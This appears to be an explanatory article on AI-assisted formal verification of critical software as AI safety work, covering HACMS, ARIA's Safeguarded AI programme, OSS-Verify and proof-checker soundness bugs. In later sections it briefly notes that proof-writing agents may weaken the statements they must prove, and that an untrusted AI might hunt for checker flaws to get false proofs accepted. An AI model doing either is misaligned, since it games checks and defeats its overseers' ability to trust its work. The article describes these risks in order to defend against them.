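# AI-Assisted Formal Verification of Critical Software as a Career in AI Safety

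## What is AI-assisted formal verification, and why is it proposed as safety work?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It is a branch of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software or hardware. For most of its history, people wrote the proofs by hand, which was so slow that only a few small, critical programs were verified. In AI-assisted formal verification, an AI system writes much of the proof, and often the program too. Some people in AI safety want to use it on the ordinary software that society depends on, such as operating systems, cryptographic libraries, and the controls of power grids and water plants, so that attackers using AI find fewer flaws to exploit. Proving how neural networks behave is a separate problem.

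### A small example

Some servers run a routine that receives messages from the internet and sends their contents back to show that the connection is alive. Each message starts with a header declaring how many bytes of data follow. Suppose an attacker sends five bytes under a header that declares 64,000. If the routine doesn't check the declared length against the actual length, it replies with the attacker's five bytes and the next 63,995 bytes in the server's memory, which may include passwords or encryption keys. In 2014 researchers at Codenomicon and Google found this mistake in the widely used OpenSSL library. Attackers could use the bug, known as Heartbleed, to take secret keys without leaving a trace, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) note in *The HACMS program*.

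The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the routine must and must not do. Write *d* for the declared length and *n* for the number of data bytes that actually arrived. Then, for every message:

- if *d* ≠ *n*, the routine rejects the message;
- if *d* = *n*, it returns exactly the *n* bytes that arrived;
- in both cases it reads no memory outside the message.

The last line is an example of memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. The program is the code that compares *d* with *n*, stops if they differ, and otherwise copies the bytes numbered 0 to *d* − 1.

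A tester would feed the routine some messages, including the five-byte one, and check the replies. Testing every possible message would take too long. With a two-byte header and five bytes of data, there are 2^56 different messages, which would take more than two years to test at a billion per second. With ten bytes of data, it would take longer than the age of the universe. A tester could try far fewer messages because only the two lengths matter here, not the contents of the data. But knowing that requires reasoning about the code, and a proof is that reasoning carried out in full.

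The proof has two cases, which together cover every possible message. If *d* and *n* differ, the comparison makes the routine reject the message before copying anything, so it reads nothing beyond the message. If they are equal, the routine copies bytes 0 to *d* − 1. Those numbers are all smaller than *n*, so every copied byte lies inside the message, and the reply holds exactly the *n* bytes that arrived. The proof therefore covers the 64,000-byte attack and any other message an attacker might send, including attacks nobody has thought of.

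A person reading a proof on paper can miss a bad step, so proof engineers write proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, whose language is strict enough for a computer to check. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the proof checker, accepts a finished proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. This check is mechanical, even if finding the proof took a long search.

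This is why a proof from an untrusted AI can still be trustworthy. Suppose a model writes a proof for the routine but skips the case where *d* is larger than *n*. The checker rejects the whole proof because that case has no argument. If the model writes 999 faulty proofs and one sound one, the checker accepts only the sound one. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Microsoft already works this way on its cryptographic library. Its paper *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes AI agents that write proofs which anyone can check independently.

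A model can still produce a valid proof of the wrong statement if it changes the specification unnoticed, so a person has to check that the proof establishes what was intended. A bug in the proof checker would be worse. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's work in this area, counts proof checkers among the software most worth verifying.

The checker is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything in practice. The trusted base also includes the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions and could, if faulty, drop the comparison of *d* with *n*. The processor must execute those instructions correctly, and the operating system must supply the right *n*. If the operating system miscounts the bytes that arrived, the routine compares *d* with a wrong number and the proof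 no longer describes the real machine. Fisher and colleagues recount how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, stress-tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but these were in an unverified front end and in the model of the hardware, which the proof didn't cover. Testing that used six years of processor time found no bugs in the part the proof covered.

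### Who promotes it

Evan Miyazono and David Dalrymple (usually known as "davidad"), former colleagues at the company Protocol Labs, separately brought the idea into AI safety.

Miyazono runs Atlas Computing, a US nonprofit that he formed in October 2023 with two people and nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. Its early pitch, *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, argued that AI could spread verification widely "in years not decades" and shift cyber risk in favour of defence. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, a 2025 talk, Miyazono added that AI could make up for the shortage of specialists. Atlas produced a report with the Topos Institute on AI tools for formal-methods practitioners (Miyazono, 2024, *Atlas Computing updates*). It then won a grant to prototype software that generates and validates specifications (Miyazono,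 March 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*). On its *Evan Miyazono* page, Schmidt Sciences lists a tool of this kind among the projects it funds.

Atlas has since widened its aim considerably, and by 2026 it was closer to an incubator than to a verification laboratory. In November 2025 it was publishing a list of new organisations that specialists might found to address neglected problems of powerful AI, according to Miyazono (2025), in *Atlas Computing updates*. In February 2026 it was recruiting "field strategists" and raising money to build such organisations itself, and Miyazono (2026), in *Atlas Computing updates*, named biosecurity and the protection of model weights alongside cybersecurity.

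Dalrymple used public money to found Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at ARIA. Its first thesis, published in early 2024, went beyond software bugs. The programme proposed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It aimed in this way to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through only with a proof that it satisfies a safety specification. ARIA (2024) divided the programme into three technical areas: tooling, machine learning and applications.

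In late 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now saw little point in paying a dedicated team to build abilities that commercial models would soon have anyway, and thought he would probably have picked no team. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for that work into tooling. It then replaced a planned round of physical-world applications with cybersecurity. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, took over as director.

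The reasons for the change were speed and politics. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", and that the programme will work on society's resilience instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might stay off the open market. The case for the work as AI safety has therefore changed. The 2024 plan tried to constrain what powerful AI could do, while the 2026 plan largely assumes that such AI will be widely available and tries to leave it fewer weak systems to attack. Part of the older aim survives in the eight cybersecurity projects that ARIA now funds, since their targets include software for containing AI agents.

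### The argument that proofs favour defenders

The argument for treating it as safety work starts with AI making software flaws easier to find. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity. A month later Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The same model found flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. ARIA cites both results, along with a January 2026 announcement by the security firm AISLE that it had discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. OpenSSL is the library that once had the Heartbleed flaw. Newer models have since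 replaced the two from Anthropic.

The method was simple. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters that a short script had the model go through the code one file at a time, look for a weakness, and test whether an attack on it succeeded, with only light guidance from experts. Attackers can write such a script too, and they have begun to use AI in earnest. ARIA also points to an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

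Patching leaves defenders at a disadvantage because they have to fix every flaw, one patch at a time, while an attacker needs only one working chain of exploits. Operators of power plants and hospital networks are also slow to install patches. They have to keep old equipment running, avoid downtime and wait for maintenance windows, so they always have a backlog of flaws with known fixes. Attackers can exploit those flaws until they are patched, and the backlog grows as bugs become easier to find.

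The proof about message lengths ruled out every over-long read in that routine, discovered or not, and not only the one caused by the 64,000-byte message. ARIA generalises from this. An attack through code alone needs an input that drives the program into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify the permitted states and prove that the program stays inside them, no such input exists for even a cleverer attacker to find. ARIA concludes that cheap proofs would give defenders a permanent advantage, because the same AI that lowers the cost of finding flaws would also lower the cost of finding proofs. The argument depends on that fall in cost, since proofs have historically been far too expensive for general use.

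The claim that attackers would have "nothing to find" holds only for the parts of a system that the proof covers. ARIA warns that correct source code can compile to a vulnerable binary and that processors leak information through side channels, and it expects AI to make attacks on those lower layers easier. Verification therefore shifts attackers to the unverified layers beneath and around the code, and it is much more valuable if those layers are few and small.

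### HACMS, the main test so far

As evidence, advocates nearly always cite High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2012. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a red team, paid to attack the systems and find their weaknesses, assessed them at the end of each 18-month phase. The threat model assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access, and that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues justify the focus on remote attacks on the grounds that one attacker can hit many vehicles at once.

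Before the vehicles were rebuilt, the red team had six weeks to attack the originals. It crashed the operator's computer for a small quadcopter, then took over the quadcopter in mid-flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, withstood the red team for less than an hour.

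In the first phase, the researchers wrote about 80,000 lines of new code for the quadcopter, much of it in a purpose-built language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the system was memory safe, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message (a more general form of the length check), and that it would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but it could not break in by radio.

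The second phase was a harder test. The quadcopter now carried two computers, one to keep it stable and one to direct its mission and communicate with the ground station. On the mission computer, the researchers ran an unverified Linux system with a camera application alongside the verified code that handled communication with the ground. They separated the two with seL4, an operating-system core that its developers had proved correct. Then they gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The attackers could run any software there, and in one flight they destroyed the camera application, but they never got out of the partition and the quadcopter kept flying. DARPA (2025) describes a later attempt against the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, which also failed. In further demonstrations, the helicopter withstood malware from a compromised USB maintenance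 device and from a camera that arrived already infected. These are the closest documented scenarios to the "physical access" that Atlas Computing claims in its pitch the red team had, and that claim is overstated.

DARPA also writes that nobody has hacked the system to this day. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the account by the red team at Draper Laboratory, credits the final vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but reports that vulnerabilities remained. The testers got an air vehicle to violate its geofence, the software boundary on where it may fly. They made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Radio communications, which the programme had largely put out of scope, still had vulnerabilities, and people without training in the tools believed they had guarantees they did not have.

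Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as reporting no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components of the final phase. Across the two accounts, the red team succeeded where specifications were wrong or nothing had been proved. HACMS therefore supports the claim that proofs remove whole classes of flaws on real machines, even when capable attackers have the source code. It is weaker evidence for the claim about AI-driven attack, because the testers were humans working to six-week limits a decade ago. A good part of the protection also came from a memory-safe language rather than from proofs about individual programs. Cofer and colleagues place their language in the same family as Rust, which any programmer can use today without proving a theorem.

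### Three objections

Most cyberattacks rely on more than flaws in code, so even perfect proofs of all software would leave most of the cost of cyberattacks in place. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of that cost is "pure cyber", a category that excludes phishing and other deception, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA still estimates a benefit of at least £1 trillion a year, starting from a European Commission figure of £5 trillion for the worldwide cost of cybercrime in 2020. That estimate deserves some suspicion, because the 30–40% comes from Google Cloud's and Verizon's annual reports on security incidents, and a share of incidents need not match a share of costs.

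The estimate could also mislead in the other direction. People worried about AI safety care most about the rare attack that takes down a power grid, and an average over ransomware and bank fraud is a poor guide to how such an attack would get in. HACMS-style isolation also helps against some of the attacks ARIA excludes. The infected camera was a supply-chain attack, and isolation contained it. ARIA replies that closing one route lets defenders focus their limited effort on the others. That seems right, though attackers will shift their effort too.

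The objection from slow adoption is harder to answer, because it follows from the argument's own premise that operators take months to install a patch. Such operators seem unlikely to replace a whole component with a verified one. Yet verified software usually arrives as a replacement, since Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. The record of adoption is not encouraging. DARPA notes that the HACMS tools are public and that parts of government and industry have taken them up, but the US Air Force did not plan a trial of the approach on its Reaper drones until 13 years after the programme began, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*.

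The best answer is to leave the old system in place and put verified software around it. HACMS did this with its Linux partition, and Fisher and colleagues compare the technique to reinforcing a building against earthquakes. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic control sites, which once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the open internet. An operator could install one without changing the machines behind it. The firewall would block malformed traffic and unauthorized users, but not a harmful command sent from a stolen but valid account.

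AI might also solve the problem without proofs, by helping defenders find and fix flaws first. The Firefox and OpenBSD results did help defenders. Ammann agrees that defenders should use AI this way, but thinks better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, while only defenders have to ship the fix. Her stronger point depends on how many flaws are left, which nobody knows. A 27-year-old bug in a heavily audited system suggests that many remain, but it could equally be one of the last. Meanwhile, AI agents are writing new code faster than any human team could, and new code brings new flaws. If bug-hunting removes nearly all the flaws from major programs, the case for proofs will be mostly limited to equipment that its owners can't patch quickly, and those owners are the least likely to install anything new.

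## Can AI make proofs cheap enough for real software?

The case for verification as a defence depends on proofs being cheap to produce. AI has already removed most of the human labour from some kinds of proof about real software, but it is less clear whether it can do the same for deeper proofs or keep them valid as the code changes.

### What proofs cost before AI

The usual example of how much work proofs can take is seL4, the operating-system core that contained the red team in HACMS. It has 8,700 lines of C, according to Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Its developers needed around 165,000 lines of Isabelle to prove that the C code meets its specification. People also quote 200,000 lines, but that figure includes libraries and generated proofs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that building seL4 took about two person-years and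 verifying it took twenty.

Verifying 8,700 lines of C in 20 person-years works out to 435 lines per person per year. At that rate, a 1,200-line program would take 2.8 person-years, and a million-line program would take about 2,300.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, needed less proof per line of code than seL4. Donaldson counts 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines describing the languages involved, and 32,000 lines of proof, or a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the ratio at eight. For seL4 it is between 19 and 23, depending on the proof count used.

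Larger programs may need even more proof than these ratios suggest. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle proofs which found that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling the statement about quadruples the proof. Engineers can reduce the total by splitting the work, since two statements of half the length together need only about half as much proof. But that requires clean interfaces between the parts, and members of the seL4 project reported that these are "rarely small or stable".

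### Four problems of scale

Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years, then switched to fuzzing, which means running a program on random inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing offered no guarantees, but it found bugs in programs with millions of lines of code. He blames the limited impact of formal methods on four problems of scale, and he now thinks AI eases three of them. ARIA funds his current project, so he has a stake in the answer, but his earlier decision to leave the field suggests he is willing to judge it critically.

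The first problem is that proofs are very long. They are hard to find but easy to check, which suits a language model that produces many candidates, some of them wrong. Donaldson dates the big improvement to the frontier models of late 2025. Tools were another obstacle, because real code has macros, inline assembly and complicated build systems, and academics had little incentive to write tools that could handle them. Coding agents can now write much of the code for those tools. Teams were hard to build because few people had the skills, and hard to coordinate because one person's small code change could break a colleague's proof. AI lowers the skill needed and can repair some of the broken proofs.

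He is less hopeful about algorithms. Some verification tools explore a program's possible states automatically, so a person doesn't have to write the proof. The number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, and a language model can't reduce that number. AI can still help with the brittleness that comes with automation. Amazon Web Services found that code it had verified in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier, could stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. An AI agent could adjust the annotations until the code verified again.

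This limit probably matters less for proof assistants. Searching for a proof is also intractable in general, but Donaldson suspects that writing one is more like programming than like solving a worst-case search problem, and that this is why language models do it well.

### What AI has proved so far

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* that formal verification was "about to become vastly cheaper". The best-known scores at the time came from a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. Models solved 82% of the Dafny specifications, 44% of those in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% of those in Lean. Max Tegmark, who worked on the benchmark, says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year on the easier task of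 proving an existing program correct.

Part of the gap between languages probably comes from the tools, since Dafny's automatic solver fills in many steps that a Lean user has to write out. The scores are also more than a year old and likely understate what current models can do. The larger weakness is that every problem comes with a written specification, which working software rarely has.

Results on production code were modest at first. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work by the company Runtime Verification on eight pieces of cryptographic code. Software translated the Rust into Lean, and AI provers then tried to finish the proofs. In February 2026 a prover called Aleph proved two theorems, each giving an upper limit on the result of the same short function. People still had to write the specifications, direct the harder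 algebra and find the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that two theorems are a tiny sample.

Microsoft has gone much further with SymCrypt, which has complete proofs for its Rust code of SHA-3, a standard hash function, and ML-KEM, a method of exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers. Test builds of Windows run this code. Engineers wrote it for speed, with separate versions for different processors, and didn't have to change it for the proofs. Microsoft writes that AI agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, though it gives no figures for hours or costs. Cryptography is also a favourable case, because a public standard already defines what the code should do.

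Other researchers report similar speeds. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) reports that Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to produce a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move in under a month. The seL4 team averaged about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, one person would need nearly four years to write as much. Lines are a crude measure, since an AI may use more lines to prove the same thing.

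Jason Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, kept unusually detailed records of his own project. Over five weeks he directed a group of Claude agents that produced a verified compiler, a small multitasking system and a processor design, along with a much larger body of mathematics. For about the last five days, a meter recorded 28 million output tokens and 57,000 new lines of Lean, and Hickey worked about 37 hours in that time. He reviewed the designs and the statements the agents were to prove, but none of the proofs.

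These accounts still don't give a price. Hickey used consumer subscriptions, which don't charge per request, and he says no one can derive a dollar cost per theorem from his records. He once measured how much verification added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the figure the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52. He is also a formal-methods specialist. Less than a third of the memory cells in the processor design he first submitted came from parts that Lean had checked.

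The largest test so far is OSS-Verify, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The method starts from fuzz harnesses, the short programs that developers already use to feed random data to a library. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

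1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program, adding checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software generates a formal statement that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.

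The agents did this for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof ran to 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, and the proofs totaled about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study. That total is 900 times the length of the whole seL4 development. The proofs are about the machine code itself, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them.

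Human labour is therefore no longer the obstacle for this kind of property. However, the machine code was for RISC-V processors, and the proofs cover only single-threaded programs. PCs and servers mostly use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to describe formally. Eight days later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Malte Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program on Linux. The proof covers only one program, but it suggests that the restriction to RISC-V is temporary.

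### The price of deeper proofs

A proof that a harness never crashes does little to show that other uses of the library are safe. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream in chunks. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But if another program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, which the library's rules allow, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end of the data, much as in the Heartbleed bug.

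Harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls have been published for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. These proofs will be harder, because the prover has to reason about sequences of any length and about the state the library keeps between calls. The cost of OSS-Verify's proofs is therefore a poor guide to the cost of verifying a whole library.

Some evidence suggests that AI can prove deeper properties too. OpenNET reports that in the same study Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to its published standard. Decompressing data correctly is a much stronger requirement than not crashing.

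HighVoltage, a project by Galois and Math, Inc. with funding from RAND, aims for this stronger kind of proof. The two teams are trying to prove that about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel follow the WireGuard protocol and are memory safe. These lines carry out the WireGuard handshake, in which two machines establish a secure connection. Galois' *High Voltage* lists VPNs, private 5G networks and industrial control systems among the users of this code. Galois is using Rocq with an established set of tools for C, while Math, Inc. is using Lean, where the tools are newer.

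At seL4's rate, the job would take one person almost three years, and HighVoltage aims to do it in days or weeks. This is a better test than most demonstrations because the sponsors chose the code in advance and any team that gets stuck will publish an account of what stopped it. Galois listed no result on its project page in late August 2026.

### Why mathematics is easier to formalise

AI has sped up machine-checked mathematics even more. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook cites a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form a computer can check takes forty hours. At that rate, a 166-page paper from OpenAI would take 6,640 hours. Cook assumes that research is twenty times harder than a textbook, which raises the estimate to 132,800 hours, but OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

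This is good evidence that AI can produce very long formal arguments, but software poses extra problems. A mathematical paper explains why its theorem is true, and the AI can follow that explanation. Most programs come with no such argument, so the prover has to discover one, including the loop invariants that Runtime Verification's engineers had to supply themselves.

Mathematicians working in Lean also share one large library of definitions and theorems. Software verification, by contrast, has dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language alone, according to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. A team that needs a result from another framework may have to prove it again.

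Verification also requires turning code into statements to prove. In a June talk, Lean (2026) conceded that doing this inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far", whether in Lean or Rocq. Four months later, OSS-Verify was working in Rocq on programs of many thousands of instructions, which weakens that objection. But its proofs were enormously long, so the difficulty may now be the cost of computing.

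### Keeping proofs valid as code changes

When software changes, its proofs have to be updated too. When the seL4 team added one feature, a new way for programs to reply to requests, updating the proofs took about a person-year. In 1979, the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that having to re-verify changed programs would doom verification, since they saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original.

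Microsoft's answer is to make the proofs part of ordinary development. When the Rust code changes, Microsoft's tools can translate it into Lean again and rerun the proofs. If a proof fails, either it needs updating or the change introduced a bug. AI agents can repair proofs that break when engineers reorganise the code without changing what it does. Donaldson thinks the 1979 objection would lose much of its force if such repairs became largely automatic.

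Proofs about compiled programs are harder to maintain, because even a small edit or a new compiler version can alter the machine code. After a patch, OSS-Verify generates a new statement and proves it. Lim and colleagues list token use and the reuse of proofs between libraries as unsolved problems. A library with frequent releases would need new proofs repeatedly, so the tokens needed to re-prove it after a routine update matter more than those needed for the first proof.

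The verification tools also change. Klaus and colleagues struggled with tools that depended on different versions of Lean. Agents should be able to take over chores like handling these mismatches.

People will still have to do some of the work. When a program's intended behaviour changes, someone has to decide what the new specification should be. An agent trying to fix a failed proof may also take a shortcut, such as weakening the statement it is meant to prove or rewriting the program so that it does nothing that could crash. OSS-Verify penalised patches and logged them for auditing, and Hickey barred the agents that wrote proofs from changing the statements.

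## How can anyone know that the specification is right?

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people need. Mathematics can't prove this, because the needs exist only in people's heads. Engineers can still look for gaps, though gaps are easy to miss even in a two-line specification.

### A network controller

Suppose a hospital has a private network with a controller, a program that admits devices or turns them away. An administrator keeps a list of authorised devices. The rule "no unauthorised device can connect" becomes:

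- if the controller admits a device, that device is on the list.

A controller that turns everyone away satisfies this clause, because it never admits anything. The specification therefore needs another one:

- if a device on the list asks to connect, the controller admits it.

The specification now requires the controller to admit exactly the devices on the list, but it doesn't cover connections that bypass the controller. On some private networks, devices connect to each other directly, and each keeps its own copy of the list, which the controller updates from time to time. Suppose someone steals a laptop. The administrator takes it off the list at 12:00, and the other devices receive the new list at 12:05. At 12:03 the thief uses the laptop to connect to a file server, which admits it because the server still has the old copy. The controller would have refused the laptop, so both clauses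 hold the whole time, and a proof of them would be correct despite the break-in.

An engineer could add a rule that no device may accept a connection from the laptop more than 30 seconds after its removal from the list. But a file server that loses contact with the controller won't be notified of the removal. To follow the rule, every device would have to refuse all connections after 30 seconds without a message from the controller, so a one-minute controller failure would cut off the whole network. In a hospital, that may be worse than five minutes of exposure to a stolen laptop. Engineers can prove that the system follows either rule, but someone who knows the hospital has to choose between them.

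### Four ways a proved system can fail

The five-minute gap comes from an incomplete specification. A proved system can also fail because the threat model is wrong, part of the trusted base is faulty, or the code faithfully implements a weak design. ARIA acknowledges all of these dangers except the weak design, and is paying a red team to look for them in the systems it funds.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a good test of how much an incomplete specification matters. Ten AI agents had written a compression program, lean-zip, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under one gigabyte. In April 2026 a tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told it to find bugs. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in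 the verified code. But it could crash the program with a 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes, because the program tried to set aside that much memory. The ten agents had proved nothing about the code that reads archive headers. Heartbleed came from a similar mistake, trusting a declared length.

Attackers can do more damage when the proved properties are narrow and users assume they are broad. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* gives the example of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library in which reviewers found serious vulnerabilities unrelated to anything its developers had proved.

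A system can still fail even if its specification lists every requirement, because the threat model may be wrong and an attacker may be able to do something the designers assumed was impossible. The hospital's controller recognises a laptop by a secret key stored on it. If the designers assume that attackers can only send messages over the network, their proof holds under that assumption, but a thief who copies the key from an authorised laptop can impersonate its owner.

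### Bugs in the verification tools

The lean-zip test also exposed a fault in the trusted base. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, was correct. When a program allocates memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If that size is close to the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to a small number. The runtime then sets aside only about 23 bytes, and the program can write far beyond them.

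A soundness bug is worse, because it lets a verification tool accept a false statement as proved. Researchers found several in 2026, often with AI. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one in the proof checker itself. It did little harm, since exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the checker, and such a program could already get false proofs accepted in more direct ways.

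Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of another bug in its checker. According to Lean's developers, the bug also defeated the separate procedure they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a different one in nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

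In September the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a function for cutting up strings of text, outside the proof checker. Other tools have similar problems. Max von Hippel, a formal-methods researcher, writes in *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* that he used a frontier AI model to check five popular tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in four, including Rocq and the Rust verifier Verus, but none in the fifth, ACL2.

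These bugs don't mean that existing proofs are wrong. An honest prover would have to hit an obscure flaw by accident, and developers fix flaws once they know about them. The bugs matter more for the claim that people can trust a proof from an AI they don't trust, because an AI under pressure to get its proof accepted might search for such a flaw. For now, reading the proof offers some protection. Von Hippel notes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including Claude, could spot the cheat, but he expects a false proof to survive human and AI review within a year. And nobody will read the 600,000-line proofs that OSS-Verify produces. Running several independent checkers is a better defence, because a false proof then has to pass all of them. Von Hippel also wants funders to pay bounties for soundness bugs.

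### HAWK and the limits of correct code

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of showing who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. By 2026 it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In July, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK.

The attack works out the secret key from the public one. It relies on a proof that this can be done by finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) with only *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, where *n* is the scheme's size parameter. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that for *n* = 512 this cuts the estimated computation needed to recover a key from 2^150 to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion. That is still far beyond any existing computer, but for a smaller version with *n* = 256 the researchers recovered a key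 within hours on one server. No production system was using HAWK, whose team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Verified code would not have stopped the attack, because it would have computed HAWK signatures exactly as the designers specified, and the attack exploits the mathematics of those signatures. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) found a separate weakness in HAWK "exactly as specified". The procedure for checking signatures barely examines a public key before using it, so an attacker can supply a specially made one.

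Cryptographers write proofs about designs as well as code. A proof about a design typically shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but cryptographers have to assume that the problem is hard. For example, the security of ML-KEM, the key-exchange method in Microsoft's verified library, depends on a lattice problem that nobody has proved to be hard.

### Proofs about the physical world

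Andrew Dickson has argued on LessWrong that a proof applies only to a mathematical model, never to the physical world, so people should be very sceptical of strong guarantees against the major AI threats. He was responding to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to use proofs to secure physical machines, such as DNA synthesisers. Proving that a synthesiser could never help to cause an epidemic would require an accurate model of biology, which nobody has. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

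The argument is much weaker against proofs about ordinary software, because engineers design chips to behave like their digital models, whereas nobody designed biology to follow a model. Steve Omohundro says today's chips match their models fairly well, but he describes an important exception called Rowhammer. In this attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells, and attackers have used it to extract cryptographic keys. A proof that assumes memory keeps whatever the program last wrote there doesn't cover this attack.

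Dickson's argument applies fully to software that controls machinery. Engineers can prove that a water plant's controller never sends the command to open two valves at once. To prove that the tank never overflows, they also need correct figures for the pumps and pipes, and a valve that responds correctly to the controller's commands. The crash of the HACMS ground vehicle was a failure of this kind.

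### What is old software supposed to do?

Much critical software is decades old, and its owners may not know everything it is supposed to do. In his post on funding, von Hippel calls it foolish to pay for AI-written, verified replacements of popular programs, because much of the intended behaviour exists only in email chains, bug reports and habits. An AI agent that has never seen those can't know which behaviour to keep. Mike Dodds of Galois is setting up a research organisation to work on specification elicitation, the problem of finding out what software is supposed to do.

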